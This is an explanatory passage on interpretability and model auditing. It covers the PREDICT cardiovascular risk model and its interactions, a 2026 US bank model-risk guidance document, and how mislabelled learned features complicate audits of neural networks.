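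Merry and colleagues argue that densely connected neural networks generally don't meet the criterion. Even a network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output has 336 connections, which form about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets, with no way to tell from the wiring which are meaningful. The count alone doesn't establish their claim, because circuit searches in language models find useful parts without trying every subset. But those circuits cover single tasks, and the criterion requires an explanation of the whole model.

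The worked example is PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke. It has 12 inputs and three interactions: age with diabetes, age with blood pressure, and blood pressure with blood pressure medication. Each variable in these interactions also has its own term, so the model satisfies strong heredity in the regression sense.

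PREDICT also shows why heredity does not guarantee modules. The explanation sorts the inputs into four groups, such as demographics and treatments, and treats the groups' effects as additive. But each of the three interactions links inputs from different groups, so someone who studies blood pressure also has to know the patient's age and medication.

Merry and colleagues drafted the explanation with generative AI and then checked it by hand, but some mistakes remain. One claim is that former smokers have a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the evidence beneath it shows 8–9%. Another is that diabetes roughly doubles a woman's risk at age 40, but the coefficients beside it imply a factor of about 2.5. A careful reader will notice the first mistake, but finding the second takes a calculation because it involves an interaction. Auditors can find both because the format puts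 each claim next to its evidence.

A model can pass this test and still be wrong about the world, as Merry and colleagues acknowledge. In PREDICT, for example, people who take blood pressure medication have a higher predicted risk because doctors prescribe it to patients who are already at risk. As with asthma, the model describes the data correctly, but a reader who took the effect as causal would draw a dangerous conclusion.

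### What bank regulators ask for

Banks already have to manage the risks of models like the lender's. The current US guidance is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued jointly in April. It lists complexity as a source of model risk and recommends a critical review by independent experts. Reviewers may examine a design's theory to judge whether the design is sound, but the guidance notes that measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical in some cases.

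The guidance's sections on developing and validating models do not call for additive models, limits on interactions or heredity. A bank could use a heredity constraint as evidence that it had kept a model simple, but it would still have to compare the model's predictions with real outcomes. The guidance is not enforceable on its own, although regulators can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

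The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, the systems to which constraints on learned features would be most relevant. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, said it plans to ask for information about how banks use AI, including these systems. The bulletin also withdrew the office's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

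Some practitioners want more attention to structure. In *Built In, Not Bolted On*, Jeong (2026) argues that developers should build constraints into the network itself, even though regulators classify AI by its purpose rather than its design. One reason Jeong gives is that risk teams are much smaller than development teams and cannot review every output. The opinion piece offers no evidence that such constraints help reviewers find faults.

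### When the auditor has to label the features

The pneumonia audit worked because everyone knew what "asthma" meant. A network that learns its own features might instead compute something like "likely to receive intensive care" and use it to lower the predicted risk of death. An auditor who labelled this feature correctly would find that effect reasonable, and might never ask which patients activate the feature. The auditor would then miss the dangerous step, from asthma to intensive care, in an earlier layer.

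Labels can also be wrong or incomplete. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes that changing one learned feature often affects several behaviors. A short label then leaves out part of what the feature does. The paper also notes that several different features can seem to explain the same behavior. An auditor may then remove one of them and leave the fault in place. A feature can also match its label and still carry other information, a problem called leakage.

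There is little evidence on how well people can audit learned features. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes six sessions in which computer science students marked the model concepts that seemed spurious to them. This is closer to such an audit than the other user studies are, but six students are too few to show how reliable these judgments would be.

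Label errors also affect a larger share of interactions than of single features. Suppose a network has 100 active features and 10 of them are mislabeled. Under strong heredity, the auditor's list has 4,950 pairs, and 945 of them, or 19%, include at least one mislabeled feature.
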